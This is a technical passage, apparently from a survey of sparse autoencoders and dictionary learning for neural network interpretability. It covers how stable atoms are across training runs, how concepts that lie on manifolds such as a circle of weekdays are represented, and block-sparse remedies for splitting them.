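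The one-to-one rule can change the result. Suppose the first run finds the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the second finds (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best one-to-one pairing has an average similarity of 0.8. If we instead matched each atom in the first run to its nearest neighbour in the second, both would match (1, 0), and the average would be 0.9 even though (0, 1) was left unmatched.

Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because their atoms are paired to match as closely as possible. Two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.13, and two sets of 512 in 128 dimensions about 0.25. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show how the agreement is distributed across atoms. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms return exactly and the rest are unrelated to anything in the first run, or that every atom has turned by 60 degrees.

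### How many atoms two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. Only 30% of the atoms were shared across seeds, one of the lowest figures reported for a large language model. Atoms also varied with the seed in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several kinds of SAE. ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on large codes were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

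An EleutherAI blog post compares two TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order and reports that about 53% of their atoms matched. The starting weights alone must have caused the differences. Narrower SAEs overlapped more. Many of the unmatched atoms were still interpretable, so an analyst couldn't have identified them as unmatched by reading their top examples.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses. This seems right for the kind of SAE they tested, but some other dictionaries are much more stable.

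### Building atoms from the data

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere, including in directions far from every activation. Fel and colleagues think this freedom causes much of the instability, so their archetypal SAE takes it away. They require

D = WA,

where each row of W has non-negative entries that sum to one. As in Convex-NMF, every atom is then a weighted average of activations, which puts it inside their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For the three images of wheels and windows, the hull is the triangle with corners (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), so an atom along (1, −1) is impossible.

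On a large dataset, W would need a column for each of about 250 million activations. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a matrix C of 32,000 K-means centres, which stay fixed while W is trained. Because the centres are averages, their hull misses the most extreme activations. The relaxed version compensates by setting D = WC + Λ, where Λ moves each atom by at most a small distance δ. Any of the usual encoders can be used, and they mostly used TopK.

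They compared dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on the vision model DINOv2, fitting each method four times:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
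| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is about as stable as the two NMF variants and reconstructs almost as well as TopK. For the class "rabbit", the second most important TopK concept in one run had no counterpart in another run closer than 0.58. The archetypal atoms for rabbits separated ears, faces and paws. A larger archetypal dictionary had an atom that was active on barbers but not on their customers.

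Fel and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries from two runs on the same data are at most 2√m‖A‖ apart, but this establishes very little about stability. Each atom in an archetypal dictionary is a weighted average of activations, so it can't be longer than the longest activation. Any two such dictionaries therefore satisfy the bound, however different they are, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

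### The collage test

Stable atoms could still be the wrong ones, so Fel and colleagues built a test with known answers. They made twelve datasets of collages. Each collage showed four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems or different birds. They ran the collages through a vision model and fitted a dictionary with exactly one atom per object. For each object, they found the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the picture.

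Averaged over the datasets, the archetypal SAEs were right 94% to 96% of the time on four vision models, compared with 81% to 83% for TopK. The gap is larger than it looks because always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with nine objects in the set and 80% with twenty. Some of the weaker methods had therefore learned little.

The test checks the codes, though, not the directions of the atoms. Every collage shows four objects. If their activations roughly add up, the vector for one object alone lies outside the convex hull, where a strict archetypal atom can't reach it. The strict version nevertheless did slightly better on average than the relaxed one. An atom can evidently detect an object well while its vector still contains some of the others, which matters for steering with it. The analyst also has to know the number of objects in advance.

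In a second test, Fel and colleagues measured the similarity between each class's weight vector in an image classifier and the atom closest to it. On ConvNeXt with 32,000 atoms, the average similarity was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the most relaxed archetypal version. With 512 atoms, however, that version scored lower than TopK. Even a perfect dictionary need not score 1, because a class's weight vector is a filter, whereas an atom is a pattern.

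### Whether the atoms are stable or just alike

All three methods in the table with stability above 0.9 also have very high coherence and a very low stable rank. If a dictionary's atoms resemble one another, almost any pairing gives high similarities, so the archetypal score may be inflated.

Stable rank is the sum of a dictionary's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For unit-length atoms, its reciprocal is the average squared cosine between the atoms and the direction they share most. A stable rank of 5.9 gives 0.17, or a typical cosine of about 0.41. If the atoms had only this direction in common, two atoms picked at random would have a similarity of about 0.17, and optimal pairing might raise the average to 0.3. That is well above chance but far below 0.927, so a shared direction can't account for most of the score.

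Near-duplicates are a more serious worry. Suppose each run scatters 50 atoms within a narrow bundle whose members all have a similarity of 0.9. Atoms matched across runs would score at least 0.9 on average, even though none of the 50 had really returned. Coherence can't show whether this happens because it measures only the closest pair, and 0.973 could come from one pair or from hundreds. It would be better to compare the matched similarity with the average similarity of each atom to its nearest neighbour *within its own dictionary*. Fel and colleagues don't give that average, but they do describe an archetypal dictionary as having low autocorrelation. The archetypal atoms also spread over about 310 dimensions, compared with 372 for TopK, by a measure that uses all the singular values. Both findings are evidence against widespread duplication.

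The starting dictionary may also affect the comparison. In the published code, each atom of the archetypal SAE begins at one of the K-means centres, in a fixed order. If all four archetypal runs used the same centres, they began with the same dictionary, while the TopK runs presumably began with different random ones. A fairer test would compute new centres for each archetypal run, or start all the TopK runs from the same dictionary. The archetypal SAE is probably more stable than TopK, but how much more is uncertain.

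### Checking the codes as well as the atoms

Two runs can learn the same dictionary but produce different codes, as the earlier example of two interchangeable pairs of atoms showed. To measure this in practice, Nelson and colleagues paired the atoms of two runs, then divided the number of atoms active in both runs for a given input by the number active in either. For TopK SAEs on the language model Pythia-160M, the atoms had a similarity of 0.813, but the overlap of the codes was only 0.398.

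Each code has 40 active atoms, so an overlap of 0.398 means the two runs share about 23 of them. Someone who explained a token by listing its active concepts would have to replace 17 of the 40 after retraining. Some of these changes are trivial, because a tiny difference in score can move an atom from 40th place to 41st. But the difference between the two codes was about half as long as a typical code, so the disagreement isn't confined to negligible coefficients.

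Nelson and colleagues tried three remedies, adding each to the previous ones: signed codes (AbsTopK), a penalty that pushes atoms used together towards right angles, and an encoder that refines the code in five steps. Each table cell gives the similarity of the atoms, then the overlap of the codes.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
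| Signed codes | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| With penalty | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| With multi-step encoder | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

The codes show the same pattern as the atoms. The multi-step encoder makes codes from repeated fits almost identical on artificial data, but on real activations they agree less than they do with plain TopK.

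Part of the explanation is that the artificial data suited the remedies. Nelson and colleagues drew the coefficients from a normal distribution, so about half of them were negative. TopK uses two opposite atoms to represent a direction with both positive and negative coefficients, so its 4,096 atoms could cover only half of the 4,096 true directions. Signed codes remove this limitation, but it may not arise with real activations. The code overlap of the best SAE also fell from 0.997 to 0.873 when the true directions were clumped instead of evenly spread.

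To separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's, Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and computed new codes for each learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical algorithm. On the artificial data with signed codes, this raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the atoms were good and the encoder was the weak part. On Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398. Apparently the dictionaries allow several codes for the same input, and the trained encoders agree partly because they are biased toward similar ones, a bias that orthogonal matching pursuit lacks. Nelson and colleagues suspect that poor optimisation causes most of the remaining instability on real data, though they add that their SAEs may have been too small.

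### Counting returns one atom at a time

An average over the dictionary doesn't show which atoms to trust. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and K = 64, changing only the starting weights. They defined an atom's reappearance rate as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

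The mean rate was about 0.75, but few atoms were near the mean. About half were stable, returning in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, returning in at most 5%.

Unstable atoms tend to respond to the spelling of words, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in the machine-written descriptions of 39% of the unstable atoms and 11% of the stable ones. The unstable atoms were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%.

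To find out how much the unstable atoms matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen atoms from the reconstruction, either unstable or stable. They removed four times as many in the unstable case, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing unstable atoms barely changed the variance explained, and GPT-2's predictions got only slightly worse when the researchers fed the altered reconstruction back into it. Removing stable atoms did much more damage.

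This isn't very surprising, since training reduces squared error and should favor the atoms that reduce it most. The measurement is also an average over all tokens, so an atom active on one token in 500 could be important for that token and still have almost no effect on the average.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those with the highest reappearance rates. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable atoms. But some atoms drifted during training towards directions that return less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction and that the unstable atoms are not pure noise.

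Pooling is a practical remedy for anyone who can do a modest number of training runs. It didn't clearly improve the atoms in other respects. On SAEBench, the pooled dictionary did slightly better at probing with a single atom (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse on two tests of removing concepts.

### Why published figures disagree

Fel and colleagues report a stability of 0.542 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, while Nelson and colleagues report 0.836 using the same kind of score. Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94% of atoms on GPT-2, compared with the 30% on Llama. These numbers reflect particular SAEs and training recipes more than SAEs in general.

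The number of active atoms has a large effect. In the DINOv2 comparison, Fel and colleagues left 10% of the codes non-zero, which is 200 atoms per input, while Nelson and colleagues used 40. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising K makes TopK less stable:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Active atoms | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
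| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU was more stable than TopK here, whereas on DINOv2 the two were equally unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a sparsity penalty in their version of JumpReLU may partly explain its stability. If so, two SAEs with the same name could differ in stability because of a term in the training loss. They also couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text, so that method's success on images may not carry over.

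The share of unstable atoms also depends on the layer, and in GPT-2 it fell from 22% in layer 4 to 3% in layer 10. Dictionary size has a less consistent effect. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Longer training helps only up to a point, since the unstable share on GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens.

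Runs are comparable only if they also match in training details other than centring and scaling. For example, Nelson and colleagues initialise the encoder as an approximate inverse of the dictionary and add a loss that keeps atoms from going unused.

The matching rule probably explains less. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest neighbours to one-to-one pairs, the set of matched atoms hardly changed, though the rule could matter more in a dictionary full of near-duplicates. The threshold matters more, because every SAE they tested looked less stable when they required a closer match. A percentage of "shared" atoms means little without the cut-off and can't be compared directly with an average similarity.

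### Unstable atoms in a shared subspace

When an atom does not return, the second dictionary may lack atoms for that atom's region of activation space, or it may cover the region with different ones. For example, rotating two perpendicular atoms by 45 degrees within their plane leaves each old atom with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest replacement, even though both pairs span the same plane.

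Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They took the leading directions of the unstable atoms in one run and measured how much of the unstable atoms in another run those directions explained. It was nearly as much as in the original run. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable atoms from their vectors alone worked about as well on other runs. So the individual atoms change between runs, but they lie in much the same part of the space.

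By a measure of effective dimension, a sample of unstable atoms occupied 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for equally many stable atoms. Any two subspaces that large overlap a good deal by chance, so the result is most convincing for the first few directions, where chance overlap is low.

An artificial example, meant to isolate the mechanism, had 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the atoms for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time.

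That number seems too low for this explanation. With a cut-off of 0.7, three atoms spaced evenly around a plane would match about three-quarters of the directions in it, so most of the learned atoms would have counted as returning if they had only rotated within the plane. They must have partly left it, perhaps by mixing with the other features. Gerasimov and colleagues say only that basis changes within a shared subspace can produce instability, not that they produce all of it.

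The most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights. On its activations, the share of stable atoms fell sharply and most atoms were unstable, but automatic descriptions of the atoms could still score well. Refitting therefore detects a failure that someone reading the descriptions would miss.

### A physics network whose atoms never settle

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a more extreme case. They fitted three SAEs to each of a set of small networks trained to solve differential equations, such as the heat equation. The average matched similarity was 0.353, compared with about 0.25 for two random dictionaries of this size. Only 1.5% of atoms had a match above 0.7, so the runs had very little in common. This is probably because 77 to 141 of the 512 atoms were active at once in a layer of only 128 neurons. With that many atoms available for each input, almost any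 set of directions can rebuild the activations, and sparsity does little to narrow the choice.

Patil and colleagues subtracted one atom's contribution from the layer and recorded where in space and time the network's solution changed. For the atoms that best tracked physical quantities, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain on average, compared with 59% for principal components. They report that this localisation was stable even though the atoms were not, and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary.

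The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite test it. They measured the stability of localisation across separately trained *networks*, and took the codes for these interventions from only the first of the three SAEs. Showing that localisation holds when the dictionary changes would require repeating the interventions with the second and third SAEs on the same network. Anyone whose atoms fail to return could run the same check by finding the best atom for the concept in each run and comparing the atoms' effects instead of their directions.

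### What a missing atom means

A single refit gives little information about any one atom. With five refits, an atom whose true reappearance rate is 0.95 has a 77% chance of returning every time, while one with a rate of 0.5 has only a 3% chance. Five refits can therefore distinguish atoms with high rates from those with low rates fairly well, but not atoms with rates in between.

If an atom repeatedly fails to return, the next step is to look for what replaced it. Another atom may be active on the same inputs but point in a different direction, as can happen with hierarchical concepts. Correlating the columns of Z across runs will find it. The atom may also have split or merged, in which case a combination of two or three atoms from the other run should closely reconstruct it. The combination has to be small because an overcomplete dictionary can reconstruct any vector with enough atoms.

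When neither search finds a replacement, the analyst should stop treating the atom as one of the network's own units. The concept may still be present in the network, and the atom may still be useful. An atom that detects legal language in new texts, or a vector that steers well, does so whether or not another run would have found it. Claims that depend on the dictionary as a whole are less safe. The claim that the network has a separate direction for contract law requires an atom that returns, and the absence of such an atom from one run isn't enough to show that the network has no concept of contract law.

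An atom that returns every time has only passed a test of consistency, which the absorbed atom in the "short" example could pass too.

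## Handling concepts that are not single directions

An atom can reappear in every refit and still represent only part of a concept. The usual reading of a dictionary gives each concept one atom and a coefficient for its strength. This works for "alcohol" or "glasses", which can be present in varying degrees, but less well for the days of the week, because a text about Thursday doesn't contain more of something than a text about Tuesday.

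### The week as a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a concept needs several dimensions. In the paper, a representation is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could fail the first condition, since they may vary independently. Breeds of dog could fail the second, since each breed could have its own direction, with only one active at a time. A circle meets both conditions, because its horizontal coordinate restricts the vertical one to two values and most points need both coordinates.

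To find such concepts, they grouped the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components. In one cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other clusters held the months and the years of the 20th century, and Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, and the circle's radius changed with it, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

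GPT-2 has the weekday circle but apparently can't calculate with it. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 right, about what guessing would give, while Mistral 7B got 31 and Llama 3 8B got 29. In those two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's subspace to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was also closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was, so positions between the seven days are meaningful.

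Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and couldn't tell whether such concepts are rare or their search was too weak.

### What a sparse dictionary does to a circle

Two perpendicular atoms span a plane, but with non-negative codes they can reach only a quarter of a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reach the whole circle, as can four atoms that point both ways along two axes. In either case, each point needs at most two active atoms.

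The alternative is to tile the circle with many atoms, each active on a short arc. If only one atom may be active, a point at angle θ from the nearest atom has a squared error of sin²θ, so more atoms mean less error. If two may be active, the reconstruction is exact, but more atoms still reduce the sum of the coefficients, which the original SAE objective penalises. For evenly spaced atoms, the averages over the circle are:

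| Atoms | Error with one active | Sum of coefficients with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

If the data contain only the seven days, a dictionary of seven atoms, with one active for each day, gives zero error and coefficients that sum to exactly 1. Neither the error nor the sum can go any lower, even though the dictionary represents one circle as seven apparently separate concepts.

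Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove general versions of both effects in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a concept fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and only K < d atoms may be active for it, the number of atoms needed to keep every error below ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−K)/K). With K = 1, halving the error takes about twice as many atoms for a circle and about 32 times as many for a six-dimensional concept. They also show that, with a small enough penalty on the coefficients, adding another direction within the subspace lowers the loss even when the atoms already span it.

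Training doesn't always reach the tiled solution. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of atoms. When they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one for each end of an axis. JumpReLU SAEs did the same.

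The flat boundary of a ReLU atom probably explains this. A boundary that cuts off a 30-degree arc at radius 1 cuts off about 122 degrees at radius 2, so the atom can't be limited to a narrow range of angles at every radius. TopK, which separates concepts by direction, may tile such data more easily, though Michaud and colleagues didn't test it.

Tiling could also leave fewer atoms for other concepts. In a simulation with one common, easily tiled concept and many rare ones, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. The varying radius of the weekday circle is a reason to doubt that they do.

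### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds active in the input. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Ordinary atoms are the special case where every manifold is a ray from the origin.

Their definitions depend on the dimension k of the flat subspace that contains the manifold. A circle has k = 2, although a single angle describes a position on it.

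- **Capture:** one fixed group of at most k atoms rebuilds every point on the manifold to within ε.
- **Shattering:** many atoms each cover a separate region, and they are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many atoms cover overlapping regions, several are active at each point, and no group of k atoms is enough.

Their theorem shows that an idealised encoder captures the manifold when some k atoms span exactly the manifold's subspace, the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. The capture error is then of the same order as the reconstruction error.

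The theorem assumes that the k atoms exist, so it is little evidence that training will find them. It also fits standard SAEs poorly, because its ideal codes can be negative and theirs can't. Two atoms with non-negative codes can't capture a circle around the origin. The three-atom and four-atom solutions can reconstruct it, but their absolute coherences are 0.5 and 1, both above the theorem's limit of 1/3. A fairer standard for ReLU and TopK SAEs would allow up to two atoms per dimension.

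Bhalla and colleagues tested the definitions on 48 artificial manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and values of K from 3 to 25, then measured how well a few atoms rebuilt each manifold's contribution. Capture was best near K = 4. It was worse at lower K, where unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and at higher K, where many redundant atoms were active for each point.

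Even in the best result, the atoms can't have captured the manifolds completely. Four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so four active atoms can't specify every position exactly.

The experiments on real activations used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as a temperature, an age, a date or a colour. Activations for days formed a circle, those for years a helix, and those for colours a bowl-shaped surface. Moving an activation step by step between the average activations for neighbouring values changed the model's predictions smoothly.

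Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and analysed those that explained at least roughly 85% of the variance. The variance explained for each manifold levelled off only when the group contained well over k atoms. On the years manifold, some atoms tracked the last digit, activating every ten years, while others tracked the decade. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. The comparison with k is too strict for non-negative codes, but the evidence from the years manifold supports the conclusion.

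Different SAEs had dissimilar atoms, but their codes for points on the same manifold were very similar. This fits the earlier finding that unstable atoms can share a reproducible subspace.

### Concepts as directions and concepts as points

Tiling suggests another kind of dictionary, in which atoms are landmarks along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues describe the two kinds as different constraints on A ≈ ZD:

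| | Directions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Length one | Any position |
| Codes | Non-negative | Non-negative, summing to one |
| Possible reconstructions | A cone from the origin | Weighted averages of the atoms |
| Capturing a manifold | A few atoms span its subspace | Landmarks lie close to it and leave no gaps |

K-means and SpaDE use points, while ReLU and TopK SAEs use directions. Points work well as landmarks along a single curve, and enough of them can reveal its loops and separate pieces.

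Landmarks fail when concepts add together. Suppose every activation is the sum of a point on a weekday circle and a point on a month circle, each of radius 1, in perpendicular planes. A landmark for "Monday in March" includes the March part, so it is at least 1 away from the weekday circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove this for manifolds in perpendicular subspaces when the second manifold stays away from the origin. Covering every combination takes 7 × 12 = 84 landmarks, while directions need at most 7 + 12 = 19 atoms, one for each day and month.

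The proof assumes that both concepts are always present. If some inputs contained only a weekday, landmarks could lie on the weekday circle, but such inputs are rare in a layer with dozens of active concepts. SpaDE explained only 62% of the variance on the Llama activations, compared with at least 84% for the direction-based SAEs, as one would expect if the concepts combine by addition.

### Making a subspace the unit

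One remedy is to give each concept a block of atoms. If Dg contains the b atoms of block g and Zg their coefficients, the factorisation becomes

A ≈ Z₁D₁ + Z₂D₂ + … + ZGDG,

with only a few blocks active in each row. This is the same product ZD with its terms grouped, so it is still dictionary learning. The sparsity constraint now counts blocks, and an active block can use all its coordinates.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) used subspaces as concepts before the 2023 unification. It takes one activation vector per image position and writes each as a sparse combination of the others. Vectors that help rebuild one another go into the same cluster, and PCA then finds a basis for each cluster. One more subspace covers everything perpendicular to all the concepts, so that the parts add up to the original activation.

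On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to cover half the squared length of a class's weight vector, while PCA, which treats each principal component as a concept, needed 146.7. But the MCD concepts had an average of 44.2 dimensions each, so MCD used more dimensions in total than PCA, roughly 210.

In a second test, Vielhaben and colleagues removed the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant. Accuracy stopped falling after they removed the first PCA concept, but it kept falling as they removed more MCD concepts. In a picture of a golden retriever, MCD also separated the head from the fur, while PCA did not. The comparison didn't include NMF, which ICE normally uses.

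MCD has the form of a block dictionary, but it is sparse only in its clustering step, which assigns each vector to one cluster. The final code can use every block. The decomposition is unique only if the blocks are linearly independent, which limits their total dimension to that of the layer. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two subspaces overlap, which isn't enough, as the earlier example of three atoms in a plane showed.

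In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) allow more blocks than would fit independently. Their block-sparse featurizers work like a TopK SAE, except that they keep the K blocks whose codes have the greatest length. The codes can be negative, because non-negative ones would confine each block to part of its subspace. A block's coordinates have to switch on together. Otherwise the block would break up into ordinary one-dimensional features, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

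On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The SAE scored low largely because the test measures how well one unit can rebuild a whole manifold, and a single atom can't rebuild a circle. A method that averages over several subspaces instead of adding them provides a more informative comparison. It scored 38%, and adding the contributions of the same subspaces raised this to about 88%.

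In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block covered curves at every angle. The curve neurons that Olah and colleagues had described, and the atoms of an earlier SAE, each responded only to a narrow range of angles. Three wave patterns, repeating once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of the block's variance. The pattern that repeats twice would explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and its 180-degree rotation.

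Dalili and Mahdavi tested a similar method, SASA, on GPT-2. It had 4,096 groups of six atoms, with 20 groups active per token. They compared it with three ordinary SAEs of the same total width, which had 120 active atoms:

| | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption (complete cases) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
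| Predictive performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Score for automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

For the third row, Dalili and Mahdavi predicted which member of a family the text mentioned, using the codes of either one group or up to six single atoms that detected the family. The groups kept this information together, but reconstruction was somewhat worse and the groups were somewhat harder to describe. The family absorption test favours groups, since it scores a whole group as one unit but ordinary atoms separately. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the group size from six to two, family absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as in the best ordinary SAE.

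Blocks can also combine concepts that should stay separate. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its subspace. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses marked objects to guide training. In the paper's illustration, a guided group responded to baseball gloves in all six images, while a group trained without guidance mixed unrelated regions.

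### Does the linear template survive?

A weakness of the template is that it describes only the plane in which the circle lies. A block for weekdays can represent the centre of the circle as easily as Tuesday, although the centre corresponds to no day. On an even circle of seven days, the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday but has only 62% of its length, so steering in a straight line between them leaves the circle. Minimising reconstruction error also does nothing to keep a manifold's atoms together, and the sparsity penalty can favour separating them. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping atoms after training as a workaround until methods treat geometric objects as the basic unit.

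The defence of dictionary learning is that a circle still lies in a flat subspace, and activations are still sums of contributions from different concepts. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are "linear" in this sense. On this view, only the rule of one atom per concept must be dropped. An analyst can group the atoms of an existing dictionary without changing Z or D, or train a dictionary with atoms grouped into blocks from the start.

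The defence seems right about how concepts combine, and the failure of landmark dictionaries supports it. But it doesn't explain the structure within each block. A block's coordinates are determined only up to rotation, so they have no fixed meaning individually, and the analyst has to find the circle by another method, such as plotting the block's principal components.

It is also unclear how many concepts need this treatment. On the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use 16. They take this as the typical dimension of a concept, but a block could equally hold three one-dimensional concepts that often occur together. One of their blocks runs from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, which might be one concept or two. Applying the irreducibility test of Engels and colleagues to the blocks would help tell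 these cases apart.

### Signs of a split manifold

Several patterns in an ordinary dictionary suggest that its atoms are pieces of one manifold, though each has other possible causes:

| Sign | Other possible cause |
|---|---|
| Atoms peak at successive values, such as neighbouring years | Separate concepts that happen to have an order |
| Atoms respond in the same kind of text but exclude each other | True alternatives, or competition for the K places |
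| Many atoms' joint contribution fits in a few dimensions | Several concepts that share a subspace |
| Atoms have very similar neighbours | Duplicated or dead atoms |
| Atoms change between refits but their span returns | Too many active atoms to fix the directions |

Similarity between atoms is the easiest sign of tiling to check, but it can mislead whether it is low or high. Seven atoms evenly spaced on a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.62 to their nearest neighbours, while 24 have 0.97. In several Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 atoms with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined closely, all those neighbours were dead. Many of the live atoms responded to single digits or letters, so training may have begun to tile something and then stopped.

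Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which atoms are active together. They record only whether each atom is active and fit an Ising model, which gives every pair of atoms a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two are active together more often than their own frequencies and the other atoms would predict, and negative if they are active together less often. A small group with mostly positive couplings suggests capture, a large group with mostly negative couplings suggests shattering, and a large group with a mixture of both suggests dilution.

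These signatures are harder to interpret when codes are non-negative. If four atoms span a circle by pointing in both directions along two axes, opposite atoms are never active together, so their couplings would be negative even though the dictionary represents the circle compactly.

On Llama, two measures separated the atoms for colours, days and temperature most clearly: the Ising couplings and, more simply, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. However, the comparison used only three atoms per manifold, and cosine similarity did find the weekday circle in GPT-2, so it is too early to discard cosine similarity. The Ising method also found a previously unlabelled group that tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

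Once a group of atoms looks promising, the analyst can add up the atoms' contributions, plot the sums, and check whether nearby points have similar meanings. A stronger test is to move an activation along the suspected curve. If the atoms together represent a circle of weekdays that the model uses, moving the activation along the arc from Monday to Wednesday should make the model predict Tuesday on the way.

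## Checking whether the atoms mean anything to people

A circle of weekdays is easy to recognise because the days have names and a fixed order, but most atoms lack such cues. The objective ‖A − ZD‖² measures only how well the codes and atoms reconstruct the activations, so it doesn't reward a dictionary for being understandable to people. Researchers hope that sparsity or non-negativity will make the atoms understandable, but they have to test this separately.

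### How atoms get their names

Analysts usually name an atom by sorting its column of Z and looking at the inputs that use it most. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues show the image crops with the largest coefficients. ICE shows five images and highlights the regions where the concept is strongest. For language models, the examples are short passages of text.

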